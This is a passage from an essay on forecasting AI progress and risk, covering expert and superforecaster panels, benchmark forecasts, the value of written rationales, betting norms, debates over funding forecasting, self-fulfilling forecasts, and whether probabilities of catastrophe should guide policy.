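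In the first survey, experts also described AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. For the second survey, the institute took the most common answers and asked respondents to forecast what percentage of the panel will agree, at the end of 2030, that each is a serious limitation. One of the options is that AI reasons shallowly outside mathematics and coding and lacks "genuine" causal and logical reasoning. This is close to the claim that AI cannot really reason, but the result will measure what experts believe in 2030, and they could be wrong.

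The panel will also vote on whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do those tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens.

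Some questions turn out to be ambiguous even after careful preparation. Murphy and colleagues dropped one about AI in school classrooms from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

Forecasts about benchmarks can also be checked sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though one reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15. It will be decades before anyone can check the experts' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.

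The institute hopes to identify the forecasters who were most accurate on questions like the programming one and see what they believe about other topics. The benchmarks could therefore influence whose opinions on catastrophe people take seriously, although short-term accuracy had almost no link to views on long-term risk in the 2022 tournament.

Benchmark results may also settle the part of a dispute that matters least. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about the economic effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

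Questions about effects can be just as easy to settle if somebody collects the data. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares American businesses' predictions of their own AI use with their later answers to a Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to the predictions. The comparison is possible because the Bureau keeps asking the same questions, and nobody runs a comparable survey of whether AI systems understand what they read.

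### Numbers without reasons

People often repeat a forecast without the reasoning behind it. The writer Ben Landau-Taylor argued in 2024 that a probability is no substitute for reasoning. He added that researchers have identified the conditions under which combined forecasts are useful, and that predictions of AGI are very far from meeting those conditions.

The essay on forecasting's "rationale-shaped hole" attributes the shortage of rationales to incentives. A tournament may set 30 to 50 questions because the organisers need that many to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, so a competitor with limited time does better to get every question roughly right than to study one deeply. The essay's author once spent half a day on a single question about the US Supreme Court and was still finding ways to improve the forecast. Prediction markets discourage explanation even more, because a trader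 who reveals a good idea too early gives away the profit.

The panel's forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems show that people can give the same probability for different reasons. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that some people who gave low forecasts thought the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that current AI could not make. Many others thought the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, made the early dates almost impossible however good AI became. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should change the first group's opinion of AI much more than the second's.

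Reasons also help people combine forecasts. Suppose a president would otherwise think it 50% likely that a terrorist leader is in a certain house, but three advisers each put the probability at 70%. If the advisers used independent evidence, the odds should rise to (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%. If all three relied on the same informant, the president's estimate should rise only to 70%.

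A forecast can be useful even without the reasons behind it. People plan around weather forecasts without studying the models, and a sudden change in a forecast can alert them to news they missed. A persuasive reason can also mislead. One panel member supported a low forecast for the Millennium problems by quoting someone who seemed a good authority at the time, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about them.

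Forecasters will explain their reasoning if they are paid to. LEAP gives prizes for the best explanations, and its participants wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. AI systems now supply explanations too. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers search the reasoning of three AI forecasting systems alongside their probabilities. Readers can check these explanations, but the explanations may not describe how the system reached its number. Kambhampati's laboratory found that a model could do just as well when its written steps were wrong.

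### Betting as a mark of standing

Some people also judge speakers by whether they bet. In an argument about Yudkowsky's dispute with Christiano, a defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that he had spent many hours looking for something the two could bet on. A critic gave him no credit for this, reasoning that anyone can appear to try, and that a community that rewards the appearance will attract people who overwhelm their opponents with talk.

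The norm of betting on predictions has a sensible defence. Most listeners cannot check every argument about AI, but they can easily learn something about a speaker from a bet. Betting can also help people who have no reputation. Vitor was a commenter on a popular blog, and the offer of a bet brought his view of image models three years of public attention.

Asking Yudkowsky to bet doesn't change the strength of his comparison between human and chimpanzee brains. The norm of asking for bets also counts against people who have good reasons to stay silent. Murphy and colleagues mention that several members of their panel skip some questions because they have inside information. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model may know more than anyone else about next year's benchmark scores but be less free to bet on them.

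The evidence that people who decline to bet lose credibility regardless of their arguments comes from exchanges like this one, so it doesn't establish how common the reaction is. Researchers could measure this by giving readers the same essay about AI, telling half of them that its author had refused a bet, and asking everyone how convincing they found the argument.

### Whether forecasting has been worth the money

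Even a critic of forecasting may start by citing a betting record. In April 2026, a forecaster who had spent about a year at the top of Manifold's rankings urged donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to stop funding forecasting. The forecaster cited this ranking, tens of thousands of dollars in winnings elsewhere and several successful bets on AI as evidence that they would gain status if forecasting proved useful, and so had no selfish reason to criticise it.

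The author estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and that people had put thousands of years of work into it. Donors to other causes could point to hens that no longer live in cages, or about 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity, but forecasting had produced no comparable example of a demonstrably better decision. The author also argued that if forecasts were so valuable, donors would mostly pay skilled teams to answer important questions, but they had mostly paid for websites and tools. The author suspected that forecasting survived because it was fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

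Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, replied that its forecasts had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. His one public example was the 2022 tournament. Its forecasters had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and the results suggested that this progress would do little to resolve disagreements about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, told the institute that these findings had contributed to its decision to fund better benchmarks. Rosenberg thought it fairer to compare the institute with research organisations such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also hard to trace.

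Rosenberg conceded that the results had fallen far short of his hopes and that both experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress. He thought it would become clear over the next few years whose forecasts deserve trust, and promised that the institute would give a fuller answer.

Other readers were not satisfied, and one objected that saying a forecast informed a policy does not show that the policy improved. Rosenberg agreed, and said the institute had shown its evidence to its funders. That may satisfy the funders, but it gives other people little reason to change their minds. The critic's case also has a gap, because a lack of public examples is weak evidence against work that is mostly confidential.

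A researcher who works on a forecasting platform for social scientists suggested finding out how much of an organisation's spending is informed by forecasts and how much the forecasts change it. If forecasts inform 1% of a £1 billion budget and make that part 5% more effective, they are worth £500,000 a year, which donors could compare with the cost of the forecasts. The researcher knew of no randomised trials of whether forecasts improve decisions, but was working on one.

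### Forecasts and benchmarks that change research

Rosenberg's public example also shows a forecast affecting its own subject, since predictions about benchmarks helped persuade a funder to pay for new benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues discuss a much larger case, Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry then planned around it, and Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

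Sarma and colleagues suggest that AGI forecasts, like Moore's law, may influence the progress they predict. An optimistic forecast can bring AGI closer by attracting money and talent, while a pessimistic one can delay it. The history of Moore's law makes this plausible, but nobody has measured how much AGI forecasts have changed the pace of AI research.

A forecast can also prevent the event it describes, which makes it hard to score fairly. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40% chance of a major AI cyberattack and another gives 10%. The government strengthens its defences in response to the first forecast, and no attack happens. The first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the second gets a better score of 0.01, although the first may have prevented the attack. Separate forecasts with and without the new defences would be fairer, and more useful to the government. Sarma and colleagues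 recommend conditional questions of this kind because an official can't tell from a single figure, such as 20%, whether a policy would change it.

Benchmarks may influence research more than forecasts do. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that benchmarks helped the field make rapid progress after decades of argument about what intelligence is. But they argue that benchmarks now "organize" research as well as measuring it. Researchers without enough computing power drop out, and the rest choose problems on which they can show a higher score. An unusual idea has to compete immediately with methods that others have tuned for years, so people may abandon it before anyone learns what it is good for.

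The main examples come from the history of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Around 2000, another method did better on the benchmarks of the day, and many researchers turned away from neural networks. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated the field until the mid-2010s.

These examples show that benchmark scores can lead researchers to neglect a good idea for years, but not how often this happens, because Lotfi and colleagues chose ideas that eventually succeeded and left out the many that scored badly and deserved to be forgotten. Neural translation also scored well on the benchmarks once it worked. Lotfi and colleagues cite evidence that AI research has become narrower, but some of that evidence concerns the influence of private companies and the use of AI tools, so it doesn't establish that benchmarks are the cause.

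Their argument is most relevant to AI safety. People can check whether a program translates a sentence correctly, but they have to decide together what counts as a safe or well-aligned system. If researchers work mainly on what benchmarks measure, and forecasters ask mainly about benchmark scores, both groups may neglect the harder question of what safety and alignment mean.

### Probabilities of catastrophe in policy

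In 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the article, and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, argued that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of motion. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases to count and no comparable theory to calculate from. In their view, this leaves only personal judgement, and expressing it as a number makes a guess look like a measurement.

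Even a good forecasting record may do little to settle a disagreement about rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. If none of them happens, the likelihood ratio favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5 (0.999¹⁰⁰ ÷ 0.99¹⁰⁰), even though their estimates differ tenfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that someone else's guess is not such a reason. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

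One reply is that officials have to judge the risk anyway. A safety rule that costs £1 billion and cuts the chance of a £1 trillion disaster by a tenth would pay for itself if the disaster is more than 1% likely. A minister who rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, and stating the figure would at least let others challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the minister should publish the reasons for it too, and that a rule that makes sense at both 0.1% and 10% is easier to defend.

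Sarma and colleagues fall between the two. They would use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, but not plan around a precise probability. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

The reply works better for risks that people can check sooner. Narayanan is one of the many co-authors of LEAP's first report, so he clearly doesn't object to all forecasting about AI. In the panel's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to both numbers. But the experts also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035.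 That implies about a 31% chance in the next nine years, which is soon enough for officials to learn something from the result.
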